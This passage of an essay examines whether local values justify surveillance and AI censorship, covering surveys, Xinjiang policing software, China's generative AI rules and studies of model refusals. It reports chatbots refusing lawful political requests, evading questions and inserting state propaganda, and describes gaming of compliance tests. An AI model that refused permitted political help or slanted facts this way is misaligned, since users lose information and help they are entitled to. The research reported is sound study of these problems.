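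Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, used list experiments to study support for the Chinese Communist Party. They ran online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people, and matched the samples to the census by age, gender, income and province. When asked directly in June, 94 per cent of respondents supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91 per cent thought the government worked for the people, and 86 per cent considered China's system of government the best they could think of. In the list experiments, the figures fell to between 65 and 70 per cent for Xi, about 65 per cent for the government and just over 50 per cent for the system.

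Only 8 per cent of the people who said they would not protest gave fear of the consequences as their reason, but in the list experiments, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting.

Researchers disagree about how much people overstate their support. Carter and colleagues put the average overstatement at 28.5 points in their introduction and 25.5 in their conclusion. In *Making the list*, Nicholson and Huang found a gap of 5 to 14 points when they asked about trust in government. They also describe an earlier face-to-face study by Wenfang Tang that found a gap of 4 points. Carter and colleagues reply that Tang's respondents had less anonymity, since an interviewer could sometimes watch them counting on their fingers. They regard their own estimates of support as an upper limit, because people answering online may still suspect that someone is monitoring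 them.

Researchers cannot simply subtract these gaps from the approval ratings for face recognition, because the list experiments asked about leaders and protest, and a question about cameras may frighten people less. People were evidently willing to criticise shopping centres. The experiments do show that direct questions measure opinion poorly when an honest answer would criticise the state. They also show that a majority of Chinese people may support their government without pressure, so fear does not explain all of the approval.

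### Approval and ignorance

People can also sincerely approve of a system without knowing what it is used for. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, argue that this is especially likely with digital surveillance, because the repression is targeted and most people never see it. According to SCCEI, at least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners or protesters through social credit, but someone who has only used the system to hire a bicycle has no reason to know this.

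In 2019 the researchers tested the argument on 750 students at three leading universities in different parts of China. They randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group received no extra information. The second read about social credit being used to keep order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. The third read about repression, such as the punishment of a citizen who had criticised the government, and the fourth read about both.

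Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered it by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 of a point, and the fall was larger among students who got their news only from state media. Learning about the drunk driver made no difference, probably because the students had already heard that side. The researchers judged only 2.8 per cent of 646 state media reports on social credit to be negative, and only one sentence in one article mentioned possible political repression.

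The average student still supported the system after reading negative information about it, so the experiment does not show that Chinese people would reject surveillance if they knew about it. The participants were also elite students who had read one short text, and they may have been too cautious to show how far their opinion had fallen.

Other studies had similar findings. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) asked students in China, Taiwan and Germany to rate the social credit system twice. Approval among the Chinese students fell from 53 per cent in the first rating to 29 per cent in the second, which suggests that many had not held a firm view. *Knowing is disturbing* combined an experiment with 50 interviews in China. People who learned about digital surveillance and censorship became only slightly more angry or afraid, but their positive feelings fell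 sharply.

The most recent of these experiments, two by Chen and Zhan (2025) in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* with more than 2,000 respondents, look at what people think the state is trying to do. They argue that people weigh the risks of surveillance against its benefits, and that their reaction depends on how intrusive it is and whether they know that the state means to control them. On this account, people who accept cameras used to catch thieves have not agreed to cameras used to catch petitioners, so a government that wants to rely on public consent has to say which use it intends.

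### What makes the police buy face recognition

Purchase records offer another way to find out what the cameras are for, without relying on what anyone says. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese police buy more face recognition after local unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports. They also searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from face recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

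The researchers compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. Their basic equation was:

$$\text{AI}_{i,t+1} = \beta\,\text{Unrest}_{i,t} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The left side is how much face recognition police in prefecture *i* bought in the quarter after *t*. The term α accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a given quarter, and γ accounts for anything permanent about a prefecture. X covers local conditions such as income, population and government revenue, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is β, the extra buying that follows extra unrest.

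They estimated that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (roughly 18 events), police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 of a standard deviation. Judging by the paper's averages, that is about 0.7 of a contract, in places that typically signed 1.7 a quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

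Something else might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, such as an economic boom that brought a city new conflicts and more money. To address this, the researchers used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in a city affects whether people there join in, but it gives the local police no separate reason to buy software. Using only the unrest that such weather predicted, the researchers got a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38. But the method involves some random draws, and when they repeated it with 100 different starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, so the effect is probably closer to 0.24.

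They also tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that favours protest produced less unrest where the police already had more face recognition. An extra standard deviation of face recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. AI that schools, hospitals and banks had bought made no significant difference.

These results are hard to explain by culture alone. A city's values do not change much between March and June, and the term γ removes lasting differences between cities. If police bought cameras because residents had always put safety before privacy, we would not expect purchases to jump after a protest.

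Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the political motive from the timing, so the study does not show why any particular official signed a contract. Police also use face recognition against ordinary crime. Some unrest is violent, and residents may want more policing afterwards. The study does not measure culture or public opinion, so it can't rule out that cultural acceptance makes surveillance easier to expand throughout China. The researchers do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

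### Xinjiang

The study provides the least evidence about Xinjiang, the home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, where surveillance has been most severe. Its main analysis leaves out contracts that provincial governments signed, which make up almost 40 per cent of the region's public security AI contracts. The software itself provides better evidence about surveillance there.

In May 2019 Human Rights Watch published *China's Algorithms of Repression*, an analysis of a phone app that connected Xinjiang's police to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform gathered information from cameras, checkpoints and phones, and flagged people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and worked with Cure53, a Berlin security company, to find out what tasks it assigned to officers.

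The app required officers to record details as small as the colour of a person's car. Hardly any of the behaviour it flagged was illegal. It directed officers' attention to 36 types of people, including those who seldom socialised with their neighbours, avoided using the front door or had enthusiastically collected money for mosques. It treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, among them WhatsApp and software for getting round censorship. Using too much electricity could also lead to an investigation.

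In December 2020 Human Rights Watch reported on a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, whom a police surveillance platform had flagged. It concluded that the authorities had detained most of them for lawful, non-violent behaviour. Uyghurs also face surveillance elsewhere in China. According to Lawfare, some systems check people's phones for a Uyghur-to-Chinese dictionary, and some face recognition cameras sound a "Uyghur alarm".

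China's government defends these measures as a fight against terrorism, not by saying that Uyghurs have no interest in privacy. The danger was real. In 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, and a bombing at a market in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed dozens more. Officials say their measures were lawful and ended such attacks, which would be a serious benefit to everyone in Xinjiang, including Uyghurs.

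The UN human rights office examined this defence in an assessment it published on 31 August 2022. It accepted that states must protect people from terrorism, but found that China's laws defined terrorism and extremism so vaguely that officials could treat ordinary religious life as a threat. It found serious human rights violations and said the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". China rejected the assessment as disinformation and published a long reply. That October the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate the assessment.

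The counter-terrorism defence fails mainly because it does not show that the measure serves the value it appeals to. Preventing a bombing is a good reason to watch someone who is buying explosives, but avoiding the front door is not evidence that someone is planning a bombing. Even if attacks stopped after 2017, that would not show that surveillance based on these categories had stopped them, since the government was also using ordinary policing and mass detention.

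Officials said in December 2019 that everyone in what they call vocational training centres had "graduated". In August 2024 the UN human rights office said many of the problematic laws and policies were still in place. Independent investigators cannot work freely in Xinjiang, so outsiders have little way to find out how much of the platform the police still use.

National approval could not justify the platform in any case, because nearly everyone giving it would be approving of something done to other people. Uyghurs make up about 0.8 per cent of China's population, so a proportional sample of Kostka's size would contain around 18 of them. If all 18 hated the surveillance and the other 2,191 respondents liked it, approval would still be 99 per cent.

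Asking more Uyghurs would not solve the problem while they were afraid to answer. Carter and colleagues found that, when asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese, the ethnic majority, to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, Han support was about 20 points higher than minority support. The people with most to fear from the state seem to have been the most likely to express support for it when they had to answer openly.

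Even an honest national vote could not take away Uyghurs' rights, because rights protect people from what a majority may want to do to them. China accepted this principle for ethnic minorities when it joined the UN treaty against racial discrimination in 1981. A majority can agree to cameras on its own streets, within the limits of human rights law, but it cannot consent on a minority's behalf to a system that singles that minority out.

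### Surveillance in democracies

A country whose people say they dislike surveillance can still have a lot of it, so culture does not seem to determine how much a country has. In the figures that Kostka and colleagues used, the United States had 15.3 surveillance cameras for every 100 people and China had 14.4. Yet only 23 per cent of Americans thought their government should "definitely" have the right to film people in public places, compared with 43 per cent in China. Many of these cameras belong to shops and households and are not connected to face recognition, so the count is weak evidence of what the police can do. But the FBI could search 641 million images by face without a warrant, and major British police forces were already scanning crowds with live cameras.

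In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more technology, which probably explains part of the gap, and the count does not show how governments use it. Beraja and colleagues note that Moscow's police have used face recognition to identify protesters. Russia and China have very different cultures, but both governments have a reason to worry about protest.

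The problem with majority approval exists in democracies too. Kostka and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of Americans trusted the police to use face recognition responsibly. About 60 per cent of white Americans did, but only 43 per cent of Black Americans, who have more reason to worry because the technology has tended to make more mistakes with minorities.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued the city, and in 2024 it agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone. Because Williams obtained this rule through a lawsuit, he did not have to persuade the majority of Americans who trusted the police with the technology.

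## Censorship of AI models defended as local values

A chatbot's refusal to answer is harder to notice and complain about than a surveillance camera. Usually only the person who asked finds out, and she can't tell whether the cause was a law, a cautious company or a gap in the model's training text. In China the law is a likely cause, because the government legally requires political limits on chatbots and describes this requirement as upholding the country's values.

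### What "core socialist values" require

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires anyone who offers a chatbot to the public to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The same clause bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, and other clauses require companies to prevent discrimination and respect privacy. Many of these latter rules would be unremarkable in Europe.

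The core socialist values are twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party adopted in 2012. Some researchers treat the list as a description of Chinese culture. *C-VARC* (2025), a large collection of rules for teaching models Chinese values, bases its framework on the list. The list includes patriotism and harmony, but also democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law.

China's official list of values, like Russia's list of traditional values, leaves the state to decide which ones take priority. Liu Xiaobo, a writer who called for an end to one-party rule, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in Chinese custody in 2017. A model that told a student about him would arguably serve democracy and freedom, but the bans in Article 4 favour refusing, which would arguably serve harmony.

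Article 2 of the Measures limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese university can build an uncensored model for its own research, and a Chinese company is not required to censor what it tells a user in Kenya. If the company's model still refuses to answer the Kenyan user, the company can hardly claim to be respecting local values.

### From a legal rule to a refusal

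Suppose a company in Hangzhou is preparing to launch a chatbot, and a user will ask it about the man who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Article 4 does not mention him, so the company has to decide how the chatbot should answer based on the article's general wording. It can shape that answer at several stages.

Under Article 17, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and be filed with the authorities before launch. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, describes the technical standard in force since November 2025. The company submits 2,000 test questions covering the official categories of risk. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90 per cent of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits, and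 it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

The 5 per cent limit should stop companies from refusing everything, but the harmless questions are not public, and CEIAS thinks companies most likely write them themselves. A company could fill the set with questions about recipes and train its model to avoid anything close to politics. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the filing.

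The training data also shapes the answer. Chinese censors have spent decades removing material about 1989, so a model trained mainly on Chinese websites will have little data about the man and the tanks, even if it has no instructions to avoid him. Companies filter the data further. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting text from the web.

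In the next stage, post-training, developers show a model examples of good answers and reward it for producing similar ones. *Adversarial Alignment* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Minzu University of China did this for sensitive subjects. They first trained a model on 33.7 gigabytes of material, including official news, government websites, policies and books. They turned foreign ministry spokespeople's remarks into questions and answers. Then they had one model write provocative questions, a second answer them, and a third discard any answer that was evasive or had the wrong values, which left 64,238 examples.

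Gao and colleagues gave an answer five points if it fully matched "the mainstream values of China" and took China's perspective, three if it was neutral, and one if it contradicted those values or was false. On the Chinese questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.86 and the researchers' own model averaged 4.80. More than a third of the available points were for questions about sovereignty, such as the status of Taiwan. The researchers measured Chinese values by agreement with official positions, not by surveying Chinese people, so a Chinese citizen who disagreed with the foreign ministry would have scored badly.

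This was an academic project, and companies may work differently, but it shows that a model can be censored without refusing to answer. The researchers threw out evasive answers because they wanted a model that would argue the government's case.

Finally, separate software can check the user's question or the model's answer. The current standard requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with political influence campaigns, found such a filter at Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. It blocked 55 of 200 prompts containing claims critical of China and returned an error message. If illegal content still gets through, Article 14 requires the company to stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter.

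A restriction that a model learned in training remains when someone copies the model, whereas a filter on a company's service affects only the people who use that service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on DeepSeek's R1, which avoided politically charged questions in several languages and passed this behaviour on to other models trained on its output. A start-up in Nairobi that builds a homework app on one of these models may import a Chinese political restriction without knowing it.

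### Nine models and 145 questions

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by the political scientists Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton, is the fullest published comparison of Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and five American ones (two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT models). They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order every time, but could not complete the full number with Ernie Bot.

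The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Pan and Xu list all the questions in a supplement. The topics range from the Tiananmen massacre to protests over lead poisoning in Jiangsu and a boycott of the film *Kung Fu Panda 2*.

BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

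The results on accuracy were more mixed. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models, and Ernie Bot also did significantly worse than GPT-3.5. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM had rates of about 8 per cent, within the American range.

Some of the inaccurate answers contradicted the premise of the question. One model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng, who spent many years in prison for advocating democracy, as a democracy activist. Another described internet censorship as lawful management and omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That answer may be an ordinary error, since models often generate false claims about people who rarely appear in their training data,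 but censorship is one reason Liu might rarely appear there.

### Separating culture from mandate

A Chinese company could offer innocent explanations for these refusals. Chinese writing may be more indirect, so a model trained on it might be more reticent. Chinese customers may want different things from a chatbot, or the companies may have had less money and computing power. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to test such explanations.

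They began by asking the same questions in English. If habits of Chinese writing caused the refusals, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese, whoever made it. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. (Ernie Bot took part only in Chinese.)

The researchers also compared sensitive topics with less sensitive ones. Thirty of the 145 questions were about things that people in China can look up on Baidu, such as Xi Jinping, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the law against domestic violence. On these questions the Chinese models refused far less often, and the gap with the American models narrowed. If general reticence or poor engineering explained the refusals, it should have affected these answers too.

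The way the researchers chose the topics makes it hard to believe that Chinese people dislike discussing the other 115, as a defender of the companies might argue. Censors removed posts about many of the events from social media because Chinese users were discussing them, and the government blocked Wikipedia pages because people might read them. This censorship would have been unnecessary if people did not want to discuss these subjects.

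The third comparison was over time. The study's version of ChatGLM came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than later Chinese models. The American models changed little over the same period. This is the weakest of the three comparisons because it depends on a single model. ChatGLM also came from a university, which may have made its developers less cautious.

Pan and Xu warn that their study does not prove regulation caused the refusals, because they observed finished models and could not see why the companies built them as they did. Refusal rates among the Chinese models ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, which also shows that companies in the same country can make very different choices. Seven of the nine models dated from 2023, so the study provides little evidence about the chatbots people use today.

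### Tests of models from 2026

Newer tests have found similar behaviour. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) with English requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and changed only the place named in each request. A request to help organize a petition, for example, might name Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns.

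The models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set abroad and 28.5 per cent of those set in invented towns. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. A general rule against political requests would not explain this difference.

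The researchers also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it expressed an opinion or tried to organize people. The models refused 24 per cent of requests to express a pro-government opinion, but 54 per cent of requests to organize people in the government's support. This difference makes more sense as a precaution by a state that worries about any crowd it has not organized than as respect for harmony or patriotism, since a rally in praise of the government offends neither. Earlier research that Pan co-wrote on Chinese social media found the same priority among human censors, who left much criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together.

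The models were less selective than those censors. They also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticized a government without trying to organize anyone. Three of the four could tell criticism from organizing when the researchers asked them to classify the requests, so their refusals were not due to confusing the two.

In Chinese, 23 per cent of the models' political responses evaded the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 per cent in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore underestimate how often Chinese-speaking users fail to get help. The difference in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was also smaller in Chinese, at about 20 percentage points compared with 62 in English, and the evasions account for only part of that change.

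Liu and colleagues make no claim about what caused the pattern. When they compared how the two countries' models handled harmful political requests, such as plans for rigging an election, the difference disappeared once they dropped the two most permissive American models. The test that changed the place is better evidence because it compares each model with itself.

CEIAS found that the restrictions can also affect answers about other countries. In April 2026 its researcher asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan, on topics ranging from food to human rights. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 replaced the answer with Chinese official language about a third of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so about a quarter of the time. Kimi's answer on how Australia views the international order began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese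 Communist Party. Qwen's answer about Taiwan's cuisine began with the statement that Taiwan is part of China.

The phrase "suits its national conditions", which Chinese officials often use to reject criticism of their human rights record, recurred in these answers. A student who asks about human rights in a third country may therefore receive an appeal to cultural difference that nobody in that country has made.

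On the ten most sensitive topics, the share of answers with substantial official content rose from 24 per cent in English to 59 per cent in Mandarin. But CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, used another AI model to score the answers, and reached the models through an intermediary that may have altered their instructions. Qwen's share stayed at roughly 14 per cent in both languages. Its makers work under the same law and in the same culture as Kimi's, so neither law nor culture fully determines how a model behaves.

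### When local text carries the state's voice

A company can obey the law of a free country and still produce a model that repeats another government's views. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces how this can happen through ordinary training data.

Researchers collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 more from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for the same passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They found substantial overlap in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of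 the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other people had copied the text elsewhere. Excluding official websites would therefore have left most of the matching text in the data.

The researchers then tested how such text affects a model. They took a small version of Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese questions were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would have meant no difference.

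Repeating the training with other Chinese news and with ordinary Chinese web text also made the model more favourable, but less so than the scripts did. The original model and the one trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both answered that China was an autocracy, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. If the model had simply been absorbing Chinese culture, ordinary Chinese writing should have shifted its answers as much as government scripts did.

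Nobody outside the large companies knows exactly what data their models were trained on, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete between 3 and almost 10 per cent of distinctive phrases from the state-coordinated articles, which suggests that the articles were in their training data. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who did not know which answer was which, found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time.

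The last of the six studies covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Other differences between the countries might explain this correlation. For example, people in some of them may like their governments more. The experiment with Llama makes the influence of state media more plausible, but it used a small model and could not reproduce how companies train large ones. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that the study does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

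The finding complicates a reasonable demand by critics of Western AI that companies train models on more local text so that the models reflect local values. In a country with a free press, that text will include disagreements among its people. But in Turkmenistan, one of the 37 countries, the state controls the news media, so a model trained on whatever was online could present the government's opinions as the nation's. People who disagree would be missing from the data because they were afraid to write anything down.

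A developer can reduce the problem by collecting text from exiles, oral histories and older books, or by paying speakers to write answers in safety. None of these sources is neutral, but using several gives the developer more than one account of what the society values.

### Russia's models

Censorship by AI models is not peculiar to China. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models, in each official UN language they supported, to describe 2,371 political figures. They found that models tended to censor most for their makers' domestic audiences. The two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia.

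Many of these refusals used identical wording. A model generates a new answer each time, so when the same sentence appears in reply to questions about different people, a filter has probably replaced the model's answer. Sberbank, which makes GigaChat, is majority-owned by the Russian state. Companies in both Russia and China have reason to fear their governments, and their models are most likely to refuse questions about domestic politics.

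The same study also found this pattern outside authoritarian states. Google's Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, refused most often when asked about political figures from the United States and other rich countries, though no American law required it to. A company may restrict answers about politicians its customers disagree about to avoid accusations of bias.

### American models and other countries' laws

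American models can also reproduce the effect of foreign censorship. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten commercial models from six companies for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Researchers in Australia asked the models in English for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about five places where people can criticize the government freely, and 34 per cent of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which punish such criticism.

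On this test some American models behaved much like a Chinese one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the freer places and 30 per cent of those about the restrictive ones, while DeepSeek-R1 refused 4 and 30 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the largest gaps, refusing 16 and 59 per cent. It made all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles, but refused all five about Xi Jinping. Its refusal to make a flyer about Turkey's president included the claim that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country".

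Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer about the king of Thailand and cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting the monarchy a crime. The user was in Australia, where that law does not apply and a Thai exile could legally draw the flyer herself.

The Oversight Board could not determine why this happened. The models may have picked up fearful ways of writing from their training data, or learned to avoid anything that might put a user in danger. Their explanations are unreliable because a model can produce a plausible reason that did not affect its answer. Concern for safety is partly justified, since someone who hands out the flyer in Bangkok could go to prison. But a model could warn her of the risk and let her decide.

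A refusal from Claude is no more useful to the user than one from Kimi, but the two differ in who required the refusal and what anyone can do about it. No known law required the American companies to protect Xi or the Thai king from a user in Australia, and some of their competitors evidently saw no need to. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, and GPT-5.2 refused at nearly the same rate for both groups of countries. A dissatisfied user could switch to one of these models. In China, every legal chatbot is overseen by the same regulator, and the government can block foreign ones under Article 20 of the Measures.

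Newer American models may also have improved. *InfoOps Bench* found that Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of requests involving claims critical of China and 70 per cent of those involving harmless political claims. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 18 per cent and 96 per cent.

Western governments also influence the political tuning of AI models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. It covers only government purchases, so companies may still sell the public models that don't meet those standards. But a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to tune all its models the same way, and an official who decides which opinions count as neutral has some of the power that Article 4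 gives to Chinese officials.

### Blasphemy, hate speech and Holocaust denial

The best case for local limits on AI starts from the fact that the same words can do different harm in different places. Germany makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust publicly in a way likely to disturb the peace, whereas the US constitution generally protects such speech. If a user in Munich asks a chatbot for a leaflet claiming that the gas chambers never existed, German law gives the company good reason to refuse. Germany carried out the murders, descendants of the victims live there, and Germans have seen where this propaganda led. A value pluralist can accept that Germany and the United States weigh free speech against the safety and dignity of Jews differently, and that each has reasons for its choice.

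One can make a similar argument about blasphemy. Many Muslims experience an insult to Muhammad as an attack on someone they love, and in some places a cartoon can set off a riot. A company in Indonesia that stops its chatbot from writing such insults shows its customers the same kind of consideration as an American company that stops its chatbot from writing racist jokes. Nobody loses access to information, and anyone can still write the insult themselves.

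These limits become harder to defend when they restrict what people can find out. A German chatbot can refuse to write the leaflet and still explain what Holocaust deniers claim and why they are wrong, and an Indonesian one can decline to mock a prophet and still describe arguments against religion. The Chinese models that would not say who Liu Xiaobo was, however, withheld facts. A refusal to write propaganda against Uyghurs would be much closer to the German case, and Article 4's ban on ethnic hatred would support it.

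It also matters whom a limit protects. Germany's law protects a minority that the state once tried to destroy, and people convicted under it can challenge the law in independent courts. A ban on harming "the nation's image" protects the people who enforce it. Blasphemy laws can do either. In Pakistan, where blasphemy can carry the death penalty, the law forbids Ahmadis, a religious minority, from calling themselves Muslims. A chatbot that closely followed these rules, which are supposed to protect believers, might refuse to help an Ahmadi explain his own faith.

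Governments can also copy the form of a defensible law. In 2014 Russia made it a crime to deny the findings of the Nuremberg tribunal, which resembles Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, but the same Russian law punishes spreading false information about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. A Russian developer could cite it to defend a chatbot that refuses to discuss Soviet crimes in Poland. Germany's law can also be challenged, because the UN Human Rights Committee objects to laws that punish people for opinions about historical facts. The German government's best answer is that its law targets a form of hatred, but that argument would not justify banning ordinary disputes among historians.

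Even a good local limit should apply only in the country that set it. Social media companies sometimes block a post only in the country whose law forbids it, and an AI company could do the same with a filter for users in Germany. If it trained the refusal into the model, the limit would also apply in countries whose people never chose it. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer and which country imposed it. A user in Munich whose leaflet was blocked would then know that German law was the reason, and an exile in Sydney could ask why a Thai law had blocked hers.

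## Companies that adapt AI to local law and culture

Localization means changing an AI product to fit a country's language, law or norms. For example, a company might block a Holocaust-denial leaflet only in Germany. Companies usually present localization as respect for their users, and often it is, but they also have reasons for it that they are less willing to discuss.

### Why companies make the appeal

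Governments buy AI for schools, hospitals and offices, so a company that refuses to adapt its product can lose a country's market to a competitor. Some of these governments also invest in AI companies. Once a company has staff and servers in a country, officials there can arrest the staff, fine the company or shut down the servers. Companies can try to soften rules before they are adopted, as Meta, IBM and Google had a chance to do when ASEAN sent them its draft guide, but they still have to operate under the final version.

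People also want products that suit them. A teacher in Tallinn wants a chatbot that knows the Estonian syllabus, and a clerk in Abu Dhabi wants one that understands Gulf Arabic. The National (2025) lists several universities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the payments company Tabby among ChatGPT's users there. A company that says it respects local values is describing this demand, and has less reason to mention contracts, investors or fines as other motives.

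OpenAI combined several of these motives in one offer. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (OpenAI, 2025), the company proposed to help governments build data centres and to give their citizens a version of ChatGPT "localized in their language and for their culture". Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. OpenAI promised to spread "democratic AI", and its examples of democratic principles included preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

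Later that month OpenAI announced its first partnership under the scheme, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* reports that OpenAI defended the deal as a way to counter China's influence, and notes that Freedom House and Human Rights Watch rate the UAE among the worst countries for political rights.

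### What localization changes

Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks a chatbot for help with an essay about her country's first president. A localized chatbot can answer in her language and follow her exam syllabus. It can also adapt its tone to local manners by using formal grammar and leaving out jokes about the dead. Or it can change the factual content of its answer by omitting that the president jailed his opponents.

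Changes to language and curriculum are the easiest to defend, because they usually give students something they lacked. Changes to tone and social norms are mostly harmless too. For example, a chatbot that leaves wine off a party menu in Kuwait takes away no one's rights. Changes to facts or political content need a much better justification, because students can't notice that something is missing if they never knew about it.

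Governments can blur these differences. A government might describe a ban on discussing homosexuality as a matter of social norms, but a gay teenager who asks how to avoid HIV needs medical facts. A curriculum can contain political claims, and a company that follows it faithfully will repeat them. So it is safer to judge a localized product by comparing its answers with those of the ordinary version than by what its makers call the change.

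### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI published its localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, on 6 February 2026. It draws on the Model Spec, the company's public document on how it intends its models to behave. Some of the promises cover every use of OpenAI's models, including those under OpenAI for Countries, while others cover only what the company calls a "first-party experience directly to consumers", such as the ordinary ChatGPT app.

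| OpenAI's promise | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Its models will not enable persecution, mass surveillance, terrorism or other severe harms | Everywhere |
| Nobody may use its models for manipulation, for exclusion or to erode participation in civic processes | Everywhere |
| It will safeguard people's privacy when they use AI | Everywhere |
| People will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Products it provides directly to consumers |
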